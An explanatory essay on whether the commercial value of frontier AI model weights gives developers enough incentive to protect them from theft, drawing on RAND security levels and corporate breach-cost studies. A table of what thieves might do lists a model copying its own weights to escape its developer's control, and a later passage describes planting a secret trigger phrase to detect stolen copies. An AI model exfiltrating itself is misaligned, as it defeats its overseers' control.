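# Does the value of model weights give frontier AI developers enough reason to secure them?

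## Why might model weights make AI developers unusually careful about security?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, consists of a very long list of numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are the model's weights. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable current models or ones close to them. Some publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet.

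Stolen model weights could do harm well beyond the company that trained the model. Frontier developers may pay to protect their weights without outside pressure, because the weights are their own most valuable property. An ordinary company that loses its customers' data passes much of the harm on to the customers, whereas a frontier developer that loses its weights also suffers a large loss itself.

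### What the files hold

Model weight files are small for what they contain. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. According to Our World in Data, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes on disk, which today's computers handle easily. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that newer frontier models run to terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes.

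Training frontier models is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4, though such estimates are very uncertain. These figures leave out most of the spending on research and development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Some of the value of that work still ends up in the weights, because developers use what they learn from experiments in the final run.

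Model weights condense a great deal of computing, data and know-how into one set of files. A rival would have to assemble all of these again to reproduce the weights from scratch. To run a stolen copy, according to RAND, it would need only the model's architecture (the recipe for combining the weights) and computing power, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

Stealing weights also differs from stealing a physical object, because the thief takes a copy. The developer still has its weights and can serve customers as before, but it is no longer the only one that can use them. The harm to the developer depends on who has the copy and what they do with it, which the developer may not learn for a long time, if ever. It also can't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked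 irreversibly.

### Private loss, external loss and the gap between them

Economists call it an externality when a decision puts costs on people who had no part in making it. A chemical plant's decisions about security are an example, because they affect people nearby. In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out that more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of the sites that the federal security programme for chemical plants was set up to protect.

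One such plant might have a tank of toxic gas and a town next door (the figures here are invented). A break-in that released the gas would cost the owner $40 million in repairs and idle time, and would cost the town $100 million. The chance of this is 10 percent a year. Night guards would cost $3 million a year and halve the chance to 5 percent. They would save the owner an expected $2 million a year (5 percent of $40 million), which is less than they cost, so the owner would not hire them. But they would save the owner and the town together an expected $7 million a year (5 percent of $140 million), more than twice their cost.

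The owner's $40 million is the private loss, L, which is the harm to the party deciding about security and to its shareholders. The town's $100 million is the external loss, E, which is the harm to anyone else. The incentive gap is the difference between the security the owner would choose for its own sake and the security that would be best once E counts. Here, the gap is the missing guards. A law that made the plant pay for the town's damage would internalize the external loss, meaning that the owner would bear it and would hire the guards out of self-interest.

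The gap can also narrow without any law if L is larger. Suppose the plant houses a machine that is very hard to replace, so that a break-in would cost the owner $80 million. The guards now save the owner $4 million a year and are worth hiring. A reinforced building would cost a further $6 million a year and cut the chance of a break-in from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would save the owner $3.2 million a year, and the owner and the town together $7.2 million. The building is worth its cost to the two together but not to the owner alone, so the owner will hire the guards but won't build it, and a gap remains.

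For a frontier developer, L would include lost sales, a lost lead over rivals and a lower company value. E would include harm to customers, the public and the state. RAND made much the same distinction in 2024. It said there had always been a commercial motive to secure AI models, and that growing worries about national security had added a second motive, the interests of the broader public. RAND also thought companies could reasonably differ widely on what good security is if they were responsible mainly for their own economic well-being, but those differences become a problem when others depend on that security.

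### Five levels of security

Calling model weights "secure" means little without saying which attackers they are secure against. RAND's 2024 study therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker, and measured each class's resources in people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale of attackers unchanged.

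| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick no particular target | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money and more access) |
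| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state backing |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. From SL4 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold and its staff tenfold. The leading states can mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year but only a handful of SL5-class ones, so whether a developer needs SL5 depends largely on how badly one of those states wants the developer's weights.

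RAND's wording is also more cautious at higher security levels. An SL1 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed fundamentally about the upper ones. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND did not say which level any developer ought to reach, so anyone who claims that incentives are "enough" has to specify that level.

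### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting developers to look after their weights runs as follows.

1. The weights are a core asset of the company.
2. Their theft would cost the company dearly, so L is large.
3. A company that bears a loss itself will pay to prevent it.
4. The usual reason to expect too little security is therefore weaker for a frontier developer than for a company whose breaches mostly hurt other people.

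Mitch and colleagues report, as one argument against government intervention, the stronger claim that market and reputational incentives already compel frontier developers to protect their intellectual property and limit the risks their models pose to society. In support, they mention that several leading developers have published security commitments and that many have the money and expertise to carry them out. Mitch and colleagues don't name anyone who holds this view.

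The first step looks solid, and RAND called the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels", but it fails where the value lies elsewhere. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so there is nothing left to steal. For other models, part of the value lies in algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how used to build models, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen weight file gives its new owner a capability it can use at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model it builds afterwards. They consider some insights more valuable in certain respects than any single model. Weights also lose value as other models catch up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a graded approach to releasing weights, describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months. If so, exclusive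 access to its weights gives a developer only a few months of advantage, though that may still be worth a lot of money.

The weak point of the second step is that the developer still has its copy of the weights after a theft. A competitor that sold the stolen model at half the price would take customers away, but an intelligence service that ran it in secret might take none. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are mostly states, so the thefts that are most expensive to prevent could be the least likely to hurt the developer itself.

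As for the third step, a company pays for protection only while it costs less than the loss the company expects to avoid, which is why the plant's owner hired the guards but left the building as it was. Some protection is also unavailable at any price. In 2024, for example, no company could have bought SL5 off the shelf. Mitch and colleagues add that developers racing one another may see security as an expense that slows them down, particularly if they think their peers are skimping on it.

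The fourth step can fail even when the other three hold, because it compares L with E. Mitch and colleagues make the usual argument that a firm may lack sufficient incentive to prevent a breach that would hurt outsiders more than the firm. A large L makes underinvestment less likely if E stays the same. But the abilities that make a model valuable to its developer may also make it dangerous in the wrong hands, in which case L and E grow together. How large E could be is disputed, and Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear power, has little precedent to show how a private company's security lapse could seriously harm society.

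They cautiously conclude that market incentives "may be insufficient", especially to protect against highly capable states. They studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, electricity and health care, most of which arose because regulators or industry bodies thought that market forces had not produced adequate safeguards. They also held 17 interviews, though with relatively few current employees of AI developers, and cited former employees who described a lax attitude to safety and security. This indirect evidence doesn't measure what a frontier developer would spend to protect its weights if left alone, but it does show that other industries, including power companies, underinvested in security even though they had valuable assets to protect.

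### How far the incentive might reach

Jeffrey Ladish gave a more specific answer in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. He accepts most of the four-step argument. He said companies do have incentives to protect their weights, because the weights are "extremely valuable IP" and most people do not want bad things to happen. He thought these incentives might be enough for developers to reach SL3, and perhaps for some to reach SL4. He did not think they would be enough for SL5, the level he believed developers needed, because he expected the leading AI companies to be among the top targets of the leading states.

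Ladish's reasons were difficulty and cost. An interim version of the RAND study had suggested that the necessary research and development might take as long as five years. Ladish said he could not check that figure and hoped it was wrong. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he called this guess poorly calibrated. If it were close to right, a company that paid for SL5 would fall behind competitors that did not.

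He also gave an example of a strong incentive failing to prevent theft. The United States spent more than $50 billion, by his account, on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter alone, yet China obtained many of the plans. The comparison with model weights is imperfect because many companies worked on the aircraft and the thieves went through the less secure ones, so the United States, which had the most to lose, did not control every point of access. A developer with the same incentive might do better if it keeps its weights in a few places of its own choosing.

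Ladish was judging the industry of early 2024, and the sums involved have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover all of the company's computing, including serving customers, so they don't measure what its weights are worth, but developers very probably have more to lose than they did when he spoke. It is harder to say how this growth affects his guess about the burden of SL5. If SL5 mostly requires a fixed sum for buildings, hardware and research, that sum is now a much smaller share of the budget, but if it mostly slows everyone's work, the burden has grown along with the companies.

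The top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), remains unfinished. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Nevo, the 2024 RAND study's lead author, has since called for outside help on a larger scale in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to reach that level.

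## Who bears the loss when an ordinary company is hacked?

Economists have measured the cost of hacking mostly at companies that lost other people's data, such as card numbers and addresses. The theft of a company's own designs or software is more like the theft of an AI developer's weights. The losses can be much larger, though there is less evidence for them.

### When the records belong to other people

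Equifax is one of the three large American credit-reporting agencies, which collect data on people's borrowing and sell it to lenders. In July 2017 it discovered that hackers had copied the records of more than 140 million people, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. It announced the theft on 7 September. Its shares fell 13.7 percent over the next trading day and at their lowest stood 34.9 percent below their earlier price, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). The chief executive resigned. In 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal regulators and the states.

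Most of the people whose records were stolen had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which gets its data from lenders, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. They had to freeze their credit files and watch for loans in their names, possibly for years, because a Social Security number is hard to change. The settlement provided up to $425 million for them, or less than $3 per person. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, so part of the harm may have been to national security, and nobody has put a dollar figure on that.

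The Equifax breach also hurt other companies. Over the seven trading days after Equifax announced it, shares of its two main rivals, TransUnion and Experian, lost more than 18 percent relative to the market. The Council of Economic Advisers thought this was probably because worried consumers were freezing their credit at all three agencies and investors expected stricter regulation. Shares of four financial companies with business links to Equifax lost more than 9 percent on average.

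Dollar estimates exist for both the company's losses and other people's in the 2014 hack of Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops. Hackers took the details of about 56 million payment cards from its tills. Home Depot lost roughly $300 million. A credit union association estimated that reissuing cards and refunding fraud cost $8 a card, or about $440 million for the card issuers. The two sums may overlap, since Home Depot later settled with the affected credit unions, and neither includes the cardholders' time and trouble. Even so, the losses to others (E) were probably larger than the company's own (L) before any lawsuits, and Home Depot had decided how to secure its tills based on its own accounts, which included only L.

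### What an incident costs the company

Equifax and Home Depot were extreme cases. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, studied 12,000 cyber incidents, including data breaches, thefts of intellectual property, phishing and privacy violations, in a private dataset compiled for insurers. He considered costs to the company such as investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost at about $200,000, roughly what such a company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue, whereas fraud is thought to cost businesses about 5 percent.

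Romanosky concluded that businesses "lack a strong incentive" to spend more on protecting data. He also allowed that companies may already be spending the right amount and need no push from government. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, objected that the figures leave out the costs to everyone else, which he considered a market failure that governments need to address. Schneier seems right on this point. A low L can explain why companies spend little, but it can't show that they spend enough, because that also depends on E.

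The costs have risen since. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a later version of the same commercial database, which now holds more than 150,000 incidents from public records. Adjusted for inflation, the median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of the company's revenue, the median loss rose from 0.08 to 0.65 percent. Among companies with revenue above $10 billion, the median loss was $2.2 million, but one incident in twenty cost more than $266 million.

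Insurance claims give a lower figure. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 38,000 American claims with recorded losses, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of them cost less than $83,000. For companies with revenue above $250 million, the median was about $283,000, and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $22 million. The two datasets probably differ so much because an incident usually has to be fairly serious to become public, while insurers also see the small ones. Verizon describes its figures as a minimum, since they exclude damage to reputation and anything the policy did not cover.

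The claims also give a rough idea of how often outsiders recover their losses from the company. Verizon counted lawsuits, regulatory penalties and card-industry fines as "external liability" and found such costs in only 6.4 percent of claims, with a median of about $22,000. That share will probably grow as slow lawsuits finish, but if outsiders regularly made companies pay for the harm, these costs would probably appear in far more claims.

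### Reading the loss from the share price

None of these totals measures lost customers or damage to a company's reputation very well. When eWeek compared Romanosky's median with other estimates, the highest was $150 million, from Deloitte, which had tried to include lost customers, stolen intellectual property and damage to the brand. The estimates vary too widely to be of much use, so economists often look at share prices instead.

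An event study estimates a company's loss from how its investors react to news of a hack. The researcher finds the day the news came out, estimates how the share price would have moved without it, and subtracts that estimate from the actual movement. The simplest estimate is the movement of the whole market. If a share falls 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −2 percent. The sum of the abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. Averaging this across many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news about each one. For a company worth $10 billion, a cumulative abnormal return of −1 percent means a loss of $100 million.

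A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn in future, so it should fall by their best estimate of all the costs to come. This gives the method a great advantage over adding up bills, which leaves out costs that can't be listed yet.

The Council of Economic Advisers applied the method to 290 incidents at 186 companies, found in the Thomson Reuters newsfeed from January 2000 to January 2017. It left out any news within seven days of an earnings announcement, and it tracked each company's share price from the day of disclosure until seven days later. The companies lost 0.8 percent of their market value on average. The average loss in dollars was $498 million, but the median was $15 million, so a few very costly incidents at very large companies account for most of the total.

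In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) looked only at hacks that exposed personal information, and checked the announcement dates by hand. Their sample held 307 attacks on 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017, and their event study used 165 of those attacks. Over three days, share prices fell by 1.09 percent at companies that had lost financial information such as card or Social Security numbers. They fell by 0.23 percent at companies that had lost other personal data, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant over three days and only weakly significant over five.

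Shareholders lost $24.2 billion in 21 attacks with known direct costs, and Kamiya and colleagues attributed more than 90 percent of that to something other than investigation, repairs and legal or regulatory penalties. They included only attacks after which the share price fell, so these losses are larger than usual. Some of the excess may be lost business, since sales growth at hacked companies dropped by about 3 percentage points relative to similar companies. Some may not be damage from the theft, but the result of investors learning how exposed the company already was. In the model in the published article (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a successful attack should not harm a financially healthy company's reputation if everyone was fully informed about the risk beforehand.

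It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. *The economics of cyber risk* (Abrardi, Comino and Grassini, 2025), a review of the research, cites one study that found no significant effect on company performance in the four quarters after a breach and another that found a loss of market value lasting up to three years. The evidence on customers is mixed too. In one survey, only 11 percent of respondents said they had stopped dealing with a company after a breach, but purchase records from an American department store showed affected customers spending 30 percent less. Newer work by Fleury and Salva, which the review also cites, suggests that the financial and reputational impact of breaches has declined over time, probably because companies are better prepared.

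Event studies also require an announcement, which is a serious limitation when the loss comes from stolen secrets. By April 2017, 48 American states had laws that made organisations tell people when someone stole their personal data. Those laws don't require notice when a design is stolen, and the company may not know about the theft. Abrardi and colleagues describe research in which managers who do know delay disclosure to protect the company's reputation or their own position. The method also can't be used on private companies, which have no daily share price. And it measures only what shareholders lose, so even a perfect event study would estimate L but not E.

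### When the company loses its own secret

The Council of Economic Advisers also sorted its incidents by type, using keywords in the headlines.

| Subject of the news | Incidents | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of intellectual property or espionage | 5 | −6.32% |
| Flooding a website with traffic to shut it down | 5 | −2.41% |
| Malicious software | 15 | −2.37% |
| Attack linked to a state, with no other type given | 14 | −1.11% |
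| Fraud | 56 | −0.69% |
| Breach of personal data | 35 | −0.56% |
| Other | 156 | −0.33% |

Investors reacted about eleven times as strongly to thefts of intellectual property as to breaches of personal data. The Council argued that the theft of personal data mainly hurts other people, and investors do not punish the company much for that. This fits the idea that L is larger when a company loses something of its own. But with only five incidents, one or two bad ones could produce the whole result. It is believable that investors react more strongly to thefts of intellectual property, but the ratio could easily be several times too high or too low.

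One of the Council's case studies describes such a loss at SolarWorld, a German maker of solar panels that had brought trade cases against its Chinese competitors. Between May and September 2012, according to American prosecutors, hackers working for the Chinese military broke into its network about 13 times and took thousands of emails and files from seven executives, including information about its costs, production, cash flow and legal strategy. A competitor could use the cash-flow figures to work out how long SolarWorld would survive a price war, and the production data to skip some research of its own. The public learned of the theft only in May 2014, when prosecutors announced charges. SolarWorld then lost 35 percent of its market value, or €178 million, and in 2017 it filed for insolvency.

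Cheap Chinese panels, which SolarWorld had complained about for years, would have hurt the company even if hackers had not stolen its files, so the hack alone does not explain its ruin. The fall in its share price also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The theft from American Superconductor (AMSC) is easier to interpret because it led to a criminal trial. The Massachusetts company made electronics and control software for wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, had contracts by early 2011 for more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. American prosecutors said that Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the software's source code in March 2011 and gave it to Sinovel. Sinovel could then run its turbines without buying the software from AMSC. It refused further deliveries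 and did not pay for earlier ones.

A federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of the theft in January 2018. Prosecutors said AMSC had lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The judge put the company's losses at more than $550 million. He imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the losses he had found. AMSC's shareholders therefore bore most of the harm, which counts as L, although the workers who lost their jobs bore part of E.

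The theft cost AMSC so much because the thief was also its main customer and used the copy to replace what it had been buying from AMSC. If an intelligence service had stolen the same code and only stored it, AMSC might have lost nothing.

The case also shows how an event study can go wrong. AMSC's shares fell around 40 percent in one day in April 2011, when the company announced that Sinovel was refusing deliveries. AMSC did not discover the theft until June. A study of how the share price reacted to the theft's disclosure would have missed the largest fall, and a researcher looking at the April announcement would have had no reason to classify it as a hack or a theft.

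The publicly known thefts of secrets are probably not typical. Investigators found these two because a competitor had turned up with the company's know-how or because prosecutors were pursuing a larger case. Thefts that do little visible harm tend to stay hidden, so the average loss from known cases may overstate the average for all thefts of secrets. The combined loss could still be higher than anyone has counted, since a company that slowly loses sales to a competitor using its secrets may never find out why. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its data also under-represent incidents that have no immediate visible effect or that no law requires companies to disclose.

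### Thefts from owners with a great deal to lose

Several owners of valuable secrets have failed to keep thieves out, even though they had more at stake than the half a billion dollars AMSC stood to lose.

In the F-35 case that Ladish described, the thieves went through contractors with weaker security. Criminals use the same route against companies. Home Depot's attackers, for example, got in with a supplier's login. The party that would bear a large loss has a reason to prevent it, but suppliers with access to the same secret may have much less to lose.

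Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, was worth roughly $600 billion when a group called Lapsus$ broke into its network in February 2022. The group claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It published some of Nvidia's source code and demanded that the company remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Nvidia confirmed that the thieves had taken employees' passwords and some proprietary information, but said it expected no disruption to its business. The members of Lapsus$ were mostly teenagers, and a London jury found in 2023 that two of them had taken part in its attacks. Nvidia failed to stop attackers far weaker than a state, but the theft doesn't seem to have cost it much. A competitor would have had trouble using the stolen code openly, and could not have produced Nvidia's chips from it without years of work and a manufacturer.

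Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, had an even plainer reason to be careful, because it was guarding money. On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether. The FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers had first compromised a developer's computer at Safe, which supplied the software Bybit used to approve large transfers. They then altered the software so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer when they were actually signing the funds over to the thieves. Bybit replaced the missing ether with loans and purchases and promised that customers would lose nothing. It therefore immediately bore nearly all of the direct loss, but the prospect of such a loss had not led it to fix this vulnerability.

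These cases prove that the prospect of a large private loss is not enough to keep out a determined attacker. They don't prove that it has no effect, because the list includes only companies whose defences failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that skilled attackers target 100 companies with a great deal to lose and 100 with little. The first group has spent heavily on security and stops 90 of the attacks, while the second stops only 50. If newspapers report the 10 large thefts but not the 50 small ones, readers will see valuable companies fail repeatedly, even though attacks on them were one-fifth as likely to succeed.

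A proper test would need to count failed attacks, which companies rarely disclose, and account for valuable companies attracting more attackers. Kamiya and colleagues found that hacked companies tended to be larger, more highly valued and richer in intangible assets than others. A company whose secrets grow more valuable might spend more on security and still suffer more thefts because more people are trying to steal them.

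The closest these data come to such a test is a trend by company size. The Cyentia Institute estimates that since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for companies with revenue below $100 million. For those above $100 billion, it has fallen by a third or by half (the study gives both figures). Possible reasons include larger security budgets, stricter regulation and a shift by criminals towards easier targets, but Cyentia has no data to separate them. The trend also covers all kinds of incidents, most of them the work of ordinary criminals, so it is weak evidence of how well the same companies would withstand a state that wanted one particular file.

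## How much would a developer itself lose if its weights were stolen?

Sinovel's theft cost AMSC more than half a billion dollars because Sinovel had been AMSC's main customer and stopped buying. No court seems to have calculated a developer's loss from stolen frontier weights, so any estimate of L has to start from the developer's finances and assumptions about what the thief would do next.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has disclosed its finances in unusual detail. On 26 October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document in which a company seeking to sell shares to the public must disclose its finances and risks. As of 19 November, it was still pursuing a listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

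### Training cost, profit and company value

People who call weights valuable may be thinking of the cost of training them, the profit they will bring in, or the value of the whole company. These sums differ greatly, and a theft would affect each differently.

A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to pay for training again, because it would still have its own copy. The cost of training is therefore a better guide to what the thief saves than to what the developer loses. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that someone who gets hold of the weights avoids spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more in talent and infrastructure. That saving explains why someone would want to steal weights.

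A developer loses profit if it sells less or has to cut its prices. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Zvi, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Only about 11 percent of that quarter's revenue was operating profit, by the company's own adjusted measure. A developer saves the cost of running the model for a customer it loses, so its profit should fall by less than the lost revenue. But it may not be able to cut its computing bill quickly. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and reported that the company can't cancel most of them. Unless Anthropic found another use for those computers,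 lost sales would reduce its profit almost dollar for dollar.

Anthropic is worth far more than a year's sales. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. By late October some put it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Most of this can't be the value of its current weights, because it also includes the staff, the customers, the computing contracts, more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, and models it has yet to train. A thief who copied the current weights would leave nearly all of that in place. Any fall in the company's value would already include investors' estimate of the lost profit, so adding the two would count the same loss twice.

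### What a thief would do with the weights

How much profit a developer loses from a theft depends on what the thief plans to do with the weights. Dave Banerjee lists the possibilities in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he calls hastily written. The table below follows his list and adds the probable effect on the developer, which he discusses for only some of them.

| What happens to the stolen copy | Probable effect on the developer's own profits |
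|---|---|
| The thief sells access to it over the internet | Small, unless the model is new and cheap to run |
| The thief studies it to learn how the developer trains models | Small, because weights reveal the architecture but little else |
| The thief removes the safeguards and uses it for surveillance or weapons | Little direct effect, since most of the harm falls on others |
| The thief sells it to another government | Small, if that government was not a likely customer |
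| The thief uses an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research | Possibly very large |
| An activist publishes it | Possibly large, because anyone with enough computing power could run it without paying |
| The model itself made the copy, to escape its developer's control | Unclear |

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few AI chips to match OpenAI on price, and OpenAI spreads its costs over far more customers. A thief might do better with an unreleased model that offered more for the money than anything on the market. But Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model and undersell the thief, although he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow it down.

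A thief would also have trouble finding customers. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and around 250 of them had brought in at least $10 million, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Companies spending that much on AI would be reckless to send their documents and code to someone selling a stolen model, and they could face lawsuits for using it.

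They might well find out that the software was stolen, too. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If it suspected that another company's service ran on a stolen copy, it could enter the phrase and check for that response. A careful thief might train the response away, and the test is useless if the thief never lets outsiders use the model.

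These arguments are weaker for China than for Russia. China has large cloud companies with their own customers, and one of them could offer a stolen model under a new name. American developers restrict access from China, so they would lose few sales there, but they could lose more in other countries where they compete with Chinese companies.

### How quickly the weights lose value

A stolen model competes with its developer only as long as customers would still choose it over newer ones. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether this limits the value of stolen weights, and Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. It matters for economic competition between countries, although he thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But if someone wants to use the model to do something terrible, the release of better models a few months later makes no difference.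 The developer's own loss therefore probably shrinks faster than the danger to everyone else.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives a rough rate for one part of this decline. Citing Epoch AI, he writes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. At that rate, matching a model that cost $400 million to train (an invented figure) would cost $200 million after six months, $100 million after a year and $25 million after two. A thief who stole the model after a year would therefore save $100 million, only a quarter of what the developer spent.

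Customers may be slower to leave than this suggests. Zvi thought Anthropic had a poor third quarter in 2026 because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, yet Anthropic's revenue was 45 percent higher than in the second quarter. By the time of the prospectus, he thought Anthropic had the best model again, with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic apparently lost the lead and regained it within months, and it grew throughout, though it might have grown much faster without competition from OpenAI. A thief with a copy of Anthropic's best model would be a weaker competitor than OpenAI, which has a famous brand, plenty of computing power and the legal right to sell its product.

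### When running the model costs more than training it

Ord also argues that stolen weights could become less valuable if developers devote a larger share of their computing power to inference, which means running a finished model. Recent models often get better answers by working on a problem for longer, which takes more computing power each time someone uses them. Ord considers a case in which the computing power used for training stays near the level of GPT-4 while the amount used for inference grows a hundredfold.

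Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and another $100 million a year to run for many customers (the figures are invented). A thief avoids the training cost, which is half of the first year's total. If running the model becomes a hundred times as expensive, the first year costs $10.1 billion and the thief still avoids only $100 million, about 1 percent. The thief would then have little advantage over a competitor that trained its own model.

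Training runs have kept growing, contrary to Ord's assumption, but by Poleg's estimate even the most expensive one costs far less than Anthropic spends on computing in a quarter. Epoch AI's figures put that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total covers more than inference, but it suggests that a thief who wanted to take over a large part of Anthropic's business would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, even with free weights.

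Ord limits his argument to thieves who use the model at roughly the developer's scale. An intelligence service that wanted help with a few hundred important tasks could afford to run it. He also considers what would happen if developers spent the extra computing during training, for example by letting a model think for a long time and then training a new model to reach the same answers quickly. Stealing the new weights would save the thief more, because they would contain the results of that thinking.

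### Thefts that go unnoticed

A developer may never learn of a theft. Nevo described how hackers, probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in a software update from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They had access for an estimated 14 months before anyone caught them. If a theft of weights stayed hidden for that long, the cost of training an equally good model would, at Ord's rate, fall to about a fifth of what it was when the weights were stolen.

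Until a theft becomes known, customers and investors can't lose confidence over it, so the developer loses only the sales that the thief takes from it. This weakens the developer's incentive to get better at detecting thefts, because although detection would help it limit the damage and repair its defences, it would also be more likely to have to explain itself to customers and shareholders.

### Where a very large loss could come from

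Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released, if the model speeds up AI research. In his example, OpenAI is 12 months of ordinary research ahead of a rival and has an internal model that makes its research five times as fast. Each month it does five months' worth of work while the rival does one, so after half a year its lead has grown to 36 months' worth of work. If the rival steals the model on the first day and has enough computing power to use it equally well, both work at the same speed and the lead stays at 12. The rival would also need less than two and a half months to do those 12 months' worth of work.

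A developer whose plans depend on such a lead could lose far more this way than through lost subscriptions. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If so, much of the company's value rests on research that hasn't happened yet, and a theft that helped a rival do it first could destroy much of that value. However, Banerjee invented the fivefold figure for the speed-up, and a rival short of chips would gain much less from the same weights.

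A rival could also put the money it saved on training toward its next model. A few hundred million dollars would not help it much in competing with a company of Anthropic's size. The money would matter more to a smaller rival that could not otherwise have afforded to train a frontier model.

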